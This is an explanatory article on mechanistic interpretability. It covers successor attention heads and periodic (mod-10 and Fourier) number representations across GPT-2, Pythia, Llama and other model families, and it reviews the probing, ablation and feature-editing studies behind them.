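# Successor heads and shared number representations across language model families

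## What are attention heads, number features and Fourier periods?

Successor heads are small components of language models that turn an item in an ordered sequence into the next one. When such a head receives "Monday", it raises the model's score for "Tuesday", and it does the same for "February" after "January" and "4" after "3". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found them in the model families GPT-2 from OpenAI, Pythia from EleutherAI and Llama-2 from Meta.

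There is a related regularity in how language models represent numbers. A model stores each entry in its vocabulary as a vector, a long list of coordinates. Across the vectors for 0, 1, 2 and so on, some parts repeat every ten steps, so 7, 17, 27 and 37 have something in common that 38 lacks. Other parts repeat every two or five steps. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found these periods in every pretrained model they examined, including several with different architectures. Both the heads and the periods emerged in training without anyone designing them, which raises the question of how far separately trained networks develop the same internal parts.

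### Inside a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks, and predicts the next token from those before it. GPT-2, Pythia and the Llama models are all transformers. A transformer first looks up each token's embedding, the vector learned during training for that vocabulary entry. The embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

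Attention heads carry information from one position to another in two separable steps. A head first assigns weights to the current position and every earlier one. The weights sum to one, and the head "attends" to a token when that token's position gets a high weight. The head then multiplies the residual vector at the attended position by a fixed matrix, the OV matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream at the current position. If the head attends wholly to a position with vector x, it adds W_OV·x.

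Gould and colleagues note that Pythia-1.4B completes "If this is January, the next is" with "February". Suppose a head at the final "is" attends to "January". Depending on its OV matrix, the head could write a vector that favours "January" again, which would make it a copying head, or one that favours "February". The attention pattern could be identical in both cases, so researchers studying successor heads concentrate on the OV matrix.

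Each layer also has an MLP block (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back into the residual stream. In GPT-2, the MLP block reads the stream after that layer's attention heads have written to it. Pythia runs its attention heads and MLP block in parallel on the same input. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) had adopted this design for efficiency in an earlier EleutherAI model, described in *GPT-NeoX-20B*.

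The unembedding matrix converts the final state of the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities. Because every component adds its output to the stream, a researcher can multiply a single head's output by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens' scores that head raises. This is useful in large models such as the biggest one in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which has 126 layers of 128 heads each, more than 16,000 heads in all.

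### How tokenizers cut up numbers

Whether a model has a vector for 37 depends on its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before the model sees it. GPT-2 uses byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters, adds the most frequent neighbouring pair in a body of text to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. It treats numbers like any other text, so common numbers tend to become single tokens and rare ones tend to be split. The outcome is haphazard, and Singh and Strouse (2024) point out in *Tokenization counts* that 710 may get its own token while 711 does not.

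Pythia uses the tokenizer of GPT-NeoX-20B, which Black and colleagues trained on the Pile text collection. Apart from its training text, this tokenizer differs from GPT-2's only in how it handles spaces, and like GPT-2's it has no fixed rule for splitting numbers. According to Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions*, Llama-2 splits every number into individual digits. Llama-3 groups digits in threes from the left, so "12345" becomes "123" and "45", and every integer from 0 to 999 is a single token.

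| Model | Treatment of digits | "37" | Integers from 0 to 999 with their own token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | learned merges, no rule | one token | 819 |
| Pythia | learned merges, no rule | one token | about 877 |
| Llama-2 | one token per digit | two tokens | 10 |
| Llama-3 | groups of up to three, from the left | one token | 1,000 |

The counts for GPT-2 and Llama-3 come from Fu and colleagues. The figure for Pythia is their count for Mamba-2.8B, which has a different architecture but uses the same tokenizer, so the count should carry over. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) also provides a direct check for Llama-3 where numbers gain a digit, listing 9, 10, 99 and 100 as one token each.

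How a tokenizer splits numbers affects what a model can learn. Hugging Face trained models of about 1.45 billion parameters from scratch on the same text mixture, varying the tokenizer and adjusting the number of layers to keep the models the same size. On five-digit arithmetic, the model with single-digit tokens reached 14% accuracy, the one with the Llama-3 scheme 3%, and the one with byte pair encoding 2%. Singh and Strouse changed only the input to GPT-3.5. Adding commas to sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, which forces the groups of three to start from the right, raised its accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%. *Goat* (2023) offers a reason why irregular splits are the hardest: if "123" becomes "12" and "3" while "234" becomes "2" and "34", the model has to learn that a token may stand for one digit or two, with no consistent pattern.

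Whole-number tokens are useful for studying number features. Llama-3's token for 37 is just an index in a vocabulary list and doesn't encode the digits 3 and 7, so if its vector shares a component with those for 27 and 47, the model learned that component in training. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives this as its reason for concentrating on Llama-3 and OLMo 2, another model with multi-digit tokens. Llama-2's embeddings can hardly be used this way because the model has number vectors only for the ten digits. Its representation of 37 has to form in later layers, after attention has combined the 3 and the 7.

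### Presence and use

A feature here is a direction or small subspace of a model's activations (the intermediate vectors it computes) that encodes a property, such as that a number ends in 7. Researchers usually look for features with a linear probe. They collect vectors for many tokens, label each with the property, fit a linear classifier or regression to some of them, and test it on the rest. Fu and colleagues used linear probes to predict n mod T (the remainder when n is divided by T) from the embedding of n.

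A successful probe shows that the information is present and easy to decode, but not that the model uses it, since later layers may be unaffected by the direction that encodes it. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, because a linear classifier can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

To show that a model uses a component, researchers have to interfere with the model's computation. In ablation, they remove or replace the component's output and measure how the predictions change. If the right answer becomes less likely, the component was contributing to it. If it doesn't, the component may still have contributed, since later layers sometimes compensate for a missing part. Gould and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a batch of text, and resampling ablation, which replaces it with the head's output on a randomly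 chosen passage. They also distinguished a head's direct effect, which is its own contribution to the logits, from its indirect effect through later components and from the total of the two.

Ablation can also test a whole explanation. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) worked out an algorithm that small networks seemed to follow. When they removed the components their explanation identified as essential, performance collapsed. Removing the parts they had classed as noise did no harm and often improved performance.

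Activation patching is more specific than ablation, which shows only that something in a component matters. The researcher runs a model on two prompts, such as one that mentions March and one that mentions June, and copies a single activation from the June run into the March run. If the prediction moves from April towards July, that activation carried information about the month, and the model used it.

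### One number on several circles

A Fourier feature with period T represents a number as an angle on a circle with T evenly spaced marks, numbered from 0. Counting 37 steps around the circle from 0 ends on the mark for the remainder when 37 is divided by T, at an angle of 360° × 37/T, or 2π·37/T in radians. The feature is a pair of directions that encode the cosine and sine of this angle.

| Period T | Remainder of 37 | Angle | Cosine, sine | Other numbers at the same point |
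|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | −1, 0 | all odd numbers |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | −0.81, 0.59 | 2, 7, 12, 17, … |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | −0.31, −0.95 | 7, 17, 27, 47, … |
| 100 | 37 | 133.2° | −0.68, 0.73 | 137, 237, 337, … |

At period 2, the sine is zero for every whole number, so the circle reduces to a single direction that separates odd numbers from even ones. Periods 2 and 5 together determine the last digit. For example, an odd number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 must end in 7.

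If activations were not noisy, the circle of period 100 would be enough to identify every number below 100. But its marks are only 3.6° apart, so if the angle for 37 can be off by 15°, it could represent any number from 33 to 41. On the circle of period 10 the marks are 36° apart, so the same error still points to a remainder of 7, and 37 is the only number between 33 and 41 that ends in 7. The long period therefore gives an approximate value, and the short ones make it exact. 37 and 137 have the same position on all four circles, which is one reason some accounts add a linear component for size and describe the combined shape as a helix.

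Circles also suit arithmetic, because adding a given number always rotates by the same angle. On the circle of period 10, adding 5 rotates any number by 180°. For example, 37 sits at 252°, and adding 180° gives 432°, which is the same position as 72°. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 42. Chughtai and colleagues express this with matrices, representing each number k as a rotation by 2πk/n and addition as the product of two rotations. The Clock algorithm, an account of how language models add, uses this property.

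To find such patterns in a real model, Fu and colleagues take the embeddings e(n) in numerical order and compute a discrete Fourier transform,

F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn), summed over n = 0, …, N − 1,

where N is 1,000 for Llama-3 and ν is a frequency in cycles per step. The squared length of F(ν) measures how strongly the embeddings vary at that frequency. A peak at ν = 1/T that stands out from its neighbours is a Fourier spike at period T.

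The periods 2, 5 and 10, which recur in language models, are related. Any pattern that repeats every ten steps is a constant plus a sum of waves with frequencies of 1/10, 2/10, 3/10, 4/10 and 5/10. A frequency of 2/10 is a period of 5, and 5/10 is a period of 2. A model that encoded only a number's last digit could therefore show spikes at all three periods. A spike describes the embeddings as a whole, and some embeddings with clear spikes still don't let a probe recover an individual number's remainder when divided by that period.

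### What would count as the same

Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained networks form the same features or circuits. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out a computation. Chris Olah and colleagues argued for universality in 2020 using evidence from image models, many of which have early-layer detectors for curves and for changes in how fine a texture is. Chughtai and colleagues later distinguished a strong form, in which the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, from a weak form, in which common principles exist but each model may implement them somewhat arbitrarily.

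Their own evidence favoured the weak form. They trained small networks on the composition rules of finite groups, which include addition on a circle of 113 numbers. The networks consistently learned the same general algorithm, but the rotations they used, the number of rotations, and the order in which they learned them varied with the random starting point. Studying one network closely would therefore not reveal these details for another.

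A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), finds more in common among the networks by describing them more abstractly, though it states that it did not examine the groups between the simplest and the most complex. The disagreement is partly about the level of description, since networks that use different rotations still count as alike if the only criterion is that they use rotations.

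Two language models may share a behaviour, such as continuing "Monday" with "Tuesday". This is easy to check but reveals little about how the models work, since a model could produce the same answer from a memorised list. They may also share a kind of component, such as an attention head whose OV matrix promotes the next item in a sequence, even if the head is in a different layer in each model and has other functions. Gould and colleagues claim that successor heads are universal in this weak sense.

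Two models share a geometry when their number vectors have the same arrangement, such as ten groups in order around a circle. The coordinates need not match, and cannot if the vectors have different numbers of dimensions. A shared causal mechanism is the strictest condition, because the models must compute the answer by the same steps, so that interfering with corresponding parts has corresponding effects. Probes and Fourier spectra can establish a shared geometry, but establishing a shared mechanism requires interventions such as ablation and patching.

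None of these guarantees the others. Llama-2 and Llama-3 may both continue "37, 38," with "39", but Llama-2 has no embedding of 37, so the two models cannot embed it with the same geometry.

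## What is a successor head, and which models have one?

A successor head is an attention head that promotes the next item in an ordered sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". Gould and colleagues (ICLR 2024) identify these heads from their weights, so they can test every head in a model without running the model on any text. They calculate which tokens a head would promote if it attended to "Monday" alone, then check whether "Tuesday" ranks above the other days. They classify a head as a successor head if it passes this test for more than half of the sequence tokens they try.

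### The test step by step

The tokens come from eight sequences:

| Sequence | Range | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 1 to 200 | 200 |
| Number words | one to twenty | 20 |
| Ordinal words | first to tenth | 10 |
| Days | Monday to Sunday | 7 |
| Day prefixes | Mon to Sun | 7 |
| Months | January to December | 12 |
| Month prefixes | Jan to Dec | 12 |
| Letters | A to Z | 26 |

Days and months wrap around, so the successor of "Sunday" is "Monday", but numbers and letters do not. Tokenizers often have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space, and the test includes both.

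To find out what a head does with each token, Gould and colleagues compute its effective OV circuit,

W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E).

The factors apply from right to left. W_E contains the embeddings of all tokens, MLP₀ is the model's first MLP block, W_OV is the head's OV matrix and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The result is a square matrix with one row and one column per vocabulary token, about 50,000 of each in GPT-2 and Pythia. Ignoring normalisation, the entry in the "Monday" column and "Tuesday" row is the amount the head adds to the logit of "Tuesday" when it attends only to "Monday". Earlier work on transformer circuits used the same product without the MLP block. Including it makes the head's input more realistic, because the first MLP block changes the residual stream before any later head reads it.

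When the input is "Monday", passing its embedding through the three remaining factors gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The test compares only the logits for the seven days of the week. The head performs succession if "Tuesday" has the highest of the seven. It fails if any other day does, including "Monday" itself, as it would for a copying head. The successor score is the share of all tested tokens on which the head succeeds.

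The threshold of one half is a convention, but it is far above chance. A head that ranked the items of each sequence at random would be right about once per sequence, because it would have a one in seven chance on each of the seven days, a one in 26 chance on each letter, and so on. It would get about eight of the 294 items in the table right, or less than 3%, and a head that only copied its input would get none.

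A single overall score can hide large differences between sequences. Because 200 of the 294 items are numbers, a head that handled numbers perfectly and failed on everything else would still score about 68% if each item counted once. The spelling variants change these proportions, but a high score still does not guarantee that a head can handle months. Gould and colleagues plot a more informative breakdown by sequence for the best heads of Pythia-1.4B, GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B.

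### Which models pass

Gould and colleagues report successor heads in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Different organisations trained these families, using different text and architectures, so the heads cannot be a quirk of one training run.

Few heads in a model score well. In Pythia-1.4B, the best is L12H0 (head 0 of layer 12, counting from zero), which scores about eight times as high as the runner-up. Since no score can exceed 100%, the runner-up scores about 12.5% or less. Any threshold between the two heads' scores would pick out only L12H0, so the exact choice of one half doesn't matter in this model.

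The choice does matter for GPT-2 Large, because its best head does not qualify as a successor head. Gould and colleagues describe it as a randomly selected model without a successor head, which suggests that other models in their survey also lacked one. GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL both have successor heads, so size alone doesn't explain the gap. GPT-2 Large may still have heads that help it count, since a head that succeeded on 45% of tokens would not qualify, and several weaker heads could contribute together. Even so, the survey supports only the claim that successor heads recur across model families, since some models evidently lack one.

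Llama-2 is hard to score on numbers because the effective OV circuit takes one token at a time, and Llama-2 has no single token for any number from 10 to 200. Gould and colleagues do not explain how they handled this. If they left out the numbers that the tokenizer splits, only 1 to 9 would remain, and words and letters would make up about nine-tenths of the items. Llama-2's score would then measure something rather different from Pythia's, which depends much more on numbers.

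### Head 9.1 in GPT-2 Small

The first signs of such a head appeared in GPT-2 Small. In *One is 1*, a hackathon report from July 2023, L, Nanda and colleagues compared how the model continues sequences of digits, number words, months, days and letters. They gave it a sequence such as "1 2 3 4" and a corrupted version in which the last item repeated the one before it, as in "1 2 3 3". They then used activation patching to restore one head at a time to its state in the uncorrupted run, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer returned.

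Head 9.1 (layer 9, head 1) had the largest effect on four of the five sequence types. It restored 21% of the preference for digits, 30% for number words, 24% for months and 29% for days. For digits, the second most effective head restored only 6%. Head 10.7 had a slightly larger effect than 9.1 on letters, but GPT-2 Small completes few letter sequences correctly and this comparison used just seven prompts. L and colleagues found that the OV part of head 9.1 mattered much more than the part that determines where it attends. The tokens the head promoted for each number were often the next number or a higher one, so they suggested that it might be a "next" head. They noticed a similar head, 19.1, in GPT-2 Medium but did not investigate it.

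Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) measured this with their own successor score in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*. Like the test of Gould and colleagues, it sends a token's representation after the first MLP layer through a head's OV matrix and the unembedding. Unlike that test, it counts a success only if the next item is among the five highest-scoring tokens in the whole vocabulary. On the numerals from 1 to 97, head 9.1 scored 87.37%, compared with an average of 3.29% for all heads in the model. On number words, it scored 90.63%, compared with an average of 2.97%.

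The same head behaved differently with months. Lan and colleagues report that it does not appear to output months, and that it gives the next rank for 31.25% of month inputs. For example, it produced "third" when given "February", and its three highest-scoring tokens for "August" were "ighth", "eighth" and "ninth".

This seems to conflict with the patching result, in which head 9.1 mattered as much for months as for digits. Both results can hold, because patching measured how much higher the model's logit was for the right month than for a wrong one. For an input of "August", "September" could have a higher logit than "August" and still rank below "eighth" and "ninth". Gould and colleagues' test also compares months only with months, so a head can pass it on "August" even when the word it promotes most strongly isn't a month. A full-vocabulary test is stricter in this respect, but accepting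 any of the top five tokens also makes it more lenient.

Lan and colleagues found a counterpart, head 20.17, in Llama-2-7B. It scored 33.3%, against an average of 0.46%, and was one of twelve heads out of 1,024 that promoted the next item. Their numeral sequences stopped at 9 because of how Llama-2 splits numbers. The one-half threshold comes from a different test on different tokens, so it does not apply to this score.

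### Roman numerals and the tuned lens

A head selected for its high score on eight sequences might not do well on others. To check this, Gould and colleagues left Roman numerals out of the main test and scored them separately in all the GPT-2 models, the Pythia models with at least a billion parameters, and the original Llama-7B. All the Pythia models tested scored highly, but Llama-7B did poorly.

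The Pythia result is good evidence that the heads do more than match a short list of familiar pairs such as "Monday" and "Tuesday". It also shows how much the score depends on comparing items within a sequence. The token "I" is both a letter, followed by "J", and a Roman numeral, followed by "II", but it has the same column in the effective OV circuit in both cases. A head can be counted as correct for both if "J" scores higher than the other letters and "II" scores higher than the other numerals, even though the head has no information about which sequence "I" belongs to.

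Another possibility is that the head adds nothing, because the residual stream already points to the next item before the head acts. Gould and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens, which trains a translator for each layer to estimate the model's final prediction from the residual stream at that layer. They used prompts that set up a sequence for the model to continue. One lists "alpha", "beta" and "gamma", introduces another list, and ends with a token such as "January". They applied the lens to GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B just after the first MLP block.

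The lens predicted the successor less than 1% of the time. It mostly predicted words that commonly follow the last token in ordinary text, such as "time" after "first" and "morning" after "Sunday". The first MLP block therefore doesn't increment the token on its own, and the head is the only other component in the effective OV circuit that could.

The experiment cannot establish Gould and colleagues' further conclusion that the successor head is critical for succession, because stopping after the first MLP block removes every later component along with the head. One of those other components could also supply the answer. In GPT-2 Small, for example, Lan and colleagues found that the model usually reaches the right item only after the MLP block in layer 9, which comes after head 9.1.

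### How the score develops in training

Gould and colleagues tracked the best successor score over the course of training, using published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals. They did this for Pythia models with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and for a model the size of GPT-2 Medium that Stanford researchers had trained.

The score grew over training, but successor heads showed no consistent phase of sudden change like the one researchers had seen with induction heads, which tend to form together in a short, recognisable period. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. The curves plot the highest score of any head at each checkpoint, so they do not necessarily follow one head throughout training.

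Gould and colleagues also take the score's growth as evidence that successor heads help a model reach a low training loss. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because much else in a model improves over the same period.

### Newer model families

Nobody appears to have published this score for Llama-3, Gemma, Qwen or OLMo. Two later studies come close, but each uses a different test.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended the weight-based approach to 20 relations, such as country to capital and verb to past tense, in six models: GPT-2 XL, two sizes of Pythia, Microsoft's Phi-2 and two sizes of Llama-3.1. They multiplied the embedding, a head's OV matrix and the unembedding, leaving out the first MLP block. For most relations, a pair counted as a success if the target ranked in the top 10 tokens, or the top 25 for Llama-3.1,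 whose vocabulary is larger. They counted a head as implementing a relation if it succeeded on 15% of the pairs.

One of the relations links a year to the following year, which is a form of succession. But Elhelo and Geva kept only pairs in which both sides are single tokens, and Llama-3's tokenizer splits a four-digit year into two tokens. This would rule out the year relation for Llama-3.1, and their correlation results for Llama-3.1 8B cover only the other 19 relations. The study shows that weight-based scores can work in a newer model family, but not whether Llama-3.1 has successor heads.

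In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) looked for successor heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its network for each token. All three models predicted the next item correctly 76% to 81% of the time on 118 five-item sequences of days, months, ordinals and numbers.

Xu selected the heads that attend most to the last item shown, relative to other positions. He attributes this criterion to Gould and colleagues, but their weight-based definition doesn't involve attention, and the two approaches can pick very different heads. In OLMo 1B, the top five candidates were all in layer 0, where heads run before the first MLP block and can't read its output, so the effective OV circuit doesn't describe any real path through them. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate gave only 7% of its attention to the last item and 91% to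 the one before. OLMo can clearly count, but it is still unknown which of its heads would pass the weight-based test.

| Study | Basis for selecting or scoring heads | Criterion | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gould and colleagues | OV matrix, after the first MLP block | next item beats the rest of its sequence for more than half of tokens | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama-2 |
| Lan and colleagues | OV matrix, after the first MLP block | next item in the top 5 of the vocabulary | GPT-2 Small, Llama-2-7B |
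| Elhelo and Geva | OV matrix, straight from the embedding | target in the top 10 or 25 for at least 15% of pairs | GPT-2 XL, Pythia, Phi-2, Llama-3.1 |
| Xu | attention pattern | five heads with the highest relative attention to the last item | Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B, OLMoE 1B-7B |

### What the score does not measure

The successor score is calculated as if a head attended only to the right token, but the OV matrix does not determine where a head attends. There is separate evidence that two heads do attend to the right token. Lan and colleagues plotted the attention of head 9.1 in GPT-2 Small and head 20.17 in Llama-2-7B on sequences whose members were separated by other words. At the final position, both heads attended strongly to the most recent member of the sequence.

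The score also simplifies the head's input. Twelve layers have written to the residual stream by the time L12H0 acts in Pythia-1.4B, but the effective OV circuit includes only the first MLP block. L12H0 still passes, which suggests that the information it needs is available very early. In a running model, though, the layers in between may change the input enough to alter what the head does.

Elhelo and Geva measured how much this matters for other relations. They ran Llama-3.1 8B on short prompts such as "This is a document about England", recorded which tokens each head promoted, and compared the results with scores computed from the weights alone. For most relations, the correlation across heads was between 0.71 and 0.95 when each head could attend only to the token in question. With normal attention, the correlation often stayed about as high, but for mapping a word to its last letter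 it fell from 0.67 to 0.36. A head's weights are therefore often, but not always, a good guide to what it does.

A high score does not show that a model needs the head. The test measures only the order of the logits, so a head could rank every successor first and still write too weakly to affect the prediction. Ablation tests this need more directly. Gould and colleagues found that removing the contribution of L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B makes some successors harder to predict.

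## What number information does a successor head read?

Head L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B uses one OV matrix to turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "3" into "4". "Monday", "first" and "1" may share a component for being first in a sequence, which the head treats the same way wherever it occurs. This would require fewer dimensions than a separate association for each token. Separate associations would be hard to fit, because a head in this model passes information through only 128 dimensions and this one increments more than 128 tokens.

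Gould and colleagues looked for such a component in the output of the first MLP block, which is also the head's input in the effective OV circuit. Ameisen and Batson (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, repeated part of this work at Anthropic on an 18-layer model. Like Gould and colleagues, they saw the token vectors change sharply between the embedding and the first MLP output.

### An index part and a domain part

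"February" is the second month, so it has an index (2) and a domain (months). The hypothesis is that its vector x is the sum of one vector for each:

x("February") ≈ v₂ + v_month.

The ordinal "second" would contain the same v₂ with a different domain vector. So x("February") − x("January") should be close to x("second") − x("first"), because each subtraction cancels the domain vector and leaves v₂ − v₁.

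To test the hypothesis, Gould and colleagues trained two linear projections, π_N to extract the index part and π_D to extract the domain part. They required the two to add to the identity, π_N + π_D = I, so that the parts of any one token always sum to exactly that token's vector. This stops the projections from discarding information or adding any of their own. The test is whether parts taken from different tokens also combine correctly, as in

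π_N·x("third") + π_D·x("January") ≈ x("March").

If the hypothesis holds, π_N keeps v₃ from "third" and removes its domain vector, while π_D removes v₁ from "January" and keeps v_month. The sum, v₃ + v_month, then represents "March". Some combinations, such as the ninth day of the week, have no answer.

Each projection has about 4.2 million entries in a model like Pythia-1.4B, whose vectors have 2,048 coordinates. That is enough to fit a few hundred tokens without finding any real structure, so accuracy on pairs held out of training matters more. Gould and colleagues decoded the right token from the combined vector with an accuracy of 1.00 on these pairs. However, the tokens in a held-out pair can both appear in other pairs used for training, so this test is easier than one on an unfamiliar sequence.

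After the combined vectors pass through the successor head, the vector built from "third" and "January" should produce "April". Accuracy at this step fell to 0.90 on held-out pairs and was only 0.125 on Roman numerals.

The drop suggests that the sum of the index and domain vectors leaves out something the head uses. Decoding only requires the sum to be closer to "March" than to any other token, so a slightly wrong vector can still decode correctly. The head multiplies the vector by its own matrix, which may amplify these errors. The head itself is unlikely to be the problem for Roman numerals, because Pythia's successor heads score highly on the actual tokens. One possible cause is that "I", "V" and "X" are also letters, so a single domain vector may describe them badly. The split into index and domain is therefore a good approximation of the head's input for most of the tested tokens, but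 not a complete account of it.

### The same split in the heads themselves

Ameisen and Batson found signs of the same structure with a different method. For each head, they computed how strongly each sequence token promotes every other. They counted a success only if the successor had the highest logit among the tokens of all the sequences, so for an input of "1", the token "2" needed a higher logit than "two" and "February" as well as "3". Their best head still succeeded on about 80% of tokens.

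For the input "1", the head scored "2" highest, followed by tokens with the same index as "2" in other sequences, such as "two", "second" and "February", and tokens from the same sequence, such as "3" and "4". A head that wrote an index part and a domain part would produce this pattern, because a token that matched either part would get some of the score. The second-best head succeeded on about 60%, and its errors were mostly tokens from related sequences, such as a number word in place of a numeral.

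Ameisen and Batson then applied independent component analysis to the matrices of all the heads, which finds a small set of patterns that are as statistically independent as possible and whose weighted sums reproduce the data. One pattern was succession with some confusion between related sequences, so that "1" led to "2", "two" and "second". Another mapped English number words and numerals to a nearly even mixture of small numbers, preserving their category but losing their position in the sequence. They consider the two patterns consistent with separate index and domain parts, but ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. The patterns are also only indirect evidence about the token vectors, because they describe what heads do to tokens.

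A shared index may be clearer in some sequences than in others. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) used probes to look for a direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B along which the members of a sequence line up in order. The order was cleanest for size adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic", less clean for the digits 0 to 9, and least clean for months. Months fit a straight line poorly because December leads back to January. If the model arranges months differently from digits, a single vector v₂ for "2" and "February" can only be approximately right.

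### Ten features for ten remainders

The projections separate the index from the domain, but they do not reveal how the index part encodes a number. Every index could have its own direction, or the vectors could lie along a line from small to large. To find out, Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on first-MLP outputs. This is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and rebuilds each vector from a few of them:

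x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant vector and the weights a₁, a₂, … are zero or positive. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the size of the weights, which pushes most weights to zero. The directions that remain active for a token are its features. The method has no information about which tokens belong to a sequence or where they come in it.

Gould and colleagues then compared the most important feature of each token. Tokens whose indices leave the same remainder when divided by 10, such as 7, 17, 27 and "seventh", often shared this feature. On average, 58.5% of the tokens with a given remainder had the same most important feature. They call these the mod-10 features, which can be labelled f₀ to f₉ by remainder.

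The remainder is a prominent part of the code but not all of it, because another feature mattered more for the other 41.5% of tokens, and f₇ alone cannot distinguish 7 from 97.

Sparse autoencoders can give misleading results, so Gould and colleagues checked the mod-10 features in ways that did not depend on the autoencoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that learned dictionaries are imperfect approximations of the model and may split one property between several features.

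They trained a linear probe to predict a token's index modulo 10 from the same kind of vector, which gives one direction per remainder. The mean cosine similarity between these directions and the corresponding mod-10 features was about 0.71. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, so 0.71 is an angle of about 45°. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions would typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so the two methods clearly found related directions, although not identical ones. Perfect agreement would be surprising, because a probe is trained to separate the classes and an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the vectors.

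The probe also correctly classified 94 of 102 non-digit tokens, none of which were in its training data. Random guessing among the ten remainders would get about ten right. A direction that identifies a numeral's remainder therefore also works for many words, as expected if the tokens share an index part.

In the third check, Gould and colleagues found single neurons that fire every ten numbers. These neurons are part of the model itself, so the pattern cannot be a product of the autoencoder or the probe. Because the mod-10 features repeat every ten steps, they are related to the Fourier features of periods 2, 5 and 10.

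### Turning "fifth" into "seventh"

These checks establish that the information is present. To test whether the successor head uses it, Gould and colleagues edited the vectors before passing them to the head. They began with the vector for "fifth", subtracted f₅ and added f₇:

x("fifth") − f₅ + f₇.

If the head takes the index from the mod-10 features, it should treat the result as though it were "seventh" and promote "eighth". Without the edit, it should promote "sixth". The same reasoning gives a predicted answer for other tokens:

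| Token | Edit | Index after the edit | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| fifth | − f₅ + f₇ | 7 | eighth |
| 23 | − f₃ + f₆ | 26 | 27 |
| March | − f₃ + f₈ | 8 | September |
| 26 | − f₆ + f₃ | 23 | 24 |

The edit does not change the domain, so "fifth" should still lead to another ordinal and "March" to another month. For numbers, the tens digit should also stay the same.

When the target remainder was larger than the original, as in the first three rows, the edit succeeded 89% of the time for the numbers 20 to 29 (40 of the 45 possible edits) and 53% of the time for months.

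Months may be harder partly because there are twelve of them. January and November both have remainder 1, and February and December both have remainder 2, so an edit that adds f₁ or f₂ does not specify a single month. This ambiguity cannot explain all the failures, because each remainder from 3 to 9 belongs to only one month. The rate for months is also far below the probe's 92% on non-digit tokens, so the head does not always respond to a remainder that a probe can read.

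The edits show that the mod-10 features can control what the head writes, but not that the model's final prediction would change accordingly. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested this with a similar edit in Llama 3 8B. They trained probes that place each digit of a number on a circle with ten marks, then gave the model prompts that added zero to a number. At layer 3, they reversed the vector's components along one probe's two directions. This moves the digit halfway around its circle, so a 3 in the units place, for example, should become an 8.

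The model produced exactly the intended number 15% of the time for the units digit, and came close 50% of the time. The 15% is well above the 0.1% expected from swapping in a random number, but well below the 89% for the successor head. The tests differ in difficulty, however, because Levy and Geva required the whole model to produce one particular number. They suggest that the model may hold a second representation of the number, or that some information had already moved to other positions before layer 3.

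### Days and letters

Adding and subtracting mod-10 features did not steer the head on days of the week or letters. Successor heads do increment these tokens, so they must read the position from other directions. The shared index part is therefore different from the mod-10 features, which seem to carry much of the index for numerals, some of it for months, and little or none that the head uses for days and letters.

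Gould and colleagues' results do not establish why. One reason may be that text often refers to months by number, as in "03/2024", which could lead a model to relate "March" to "3". Text seldom refers to Wednesday as day 3 or to the letter C as number 3.

The length of the cycle may also matter. Weekdays repeat every seven steps, so a pattern that repeats every ten doesn't suit them. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange days and months in circles. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extended a probe built from sine waves to such ordered words, and the probe decoded them with high accuracy in every model tested. Because a week has only seven days, each weekday fit had just six examples to learn from, so the evidence is weaker than for numbers. If a model does represent weekdays on a separate circle, replacing f₂ with f₅ would leave that circle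 unchanged, and the head would still receive "Tuesday".

### The bias towards larger items

Besides promoting the next item, a successor head given "5" tends to assign higher logits to numbers above 5 than to numbers below it. Gould and colleagues call this a greater-than bias. Similarly, Ameisen and Batson's best head almost always suppressed earlier items in the same sequence. This is useful when continuing a list, because items already used are usually the wrong answer.

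Gould and colleagues found that the mod-10 features do not produce the bias towards larger items that the head shows with real tokens. This is partly because a remainder does not determine a number's size. The feature f₅ is the same for 5 and 95, so it can't cause the head to promote 40 after 5 and suppress it after 95. The features could still favour higher last digits over lower ones, but they don't. The bias must therefore come from information about size that the mod-10 features leave out.

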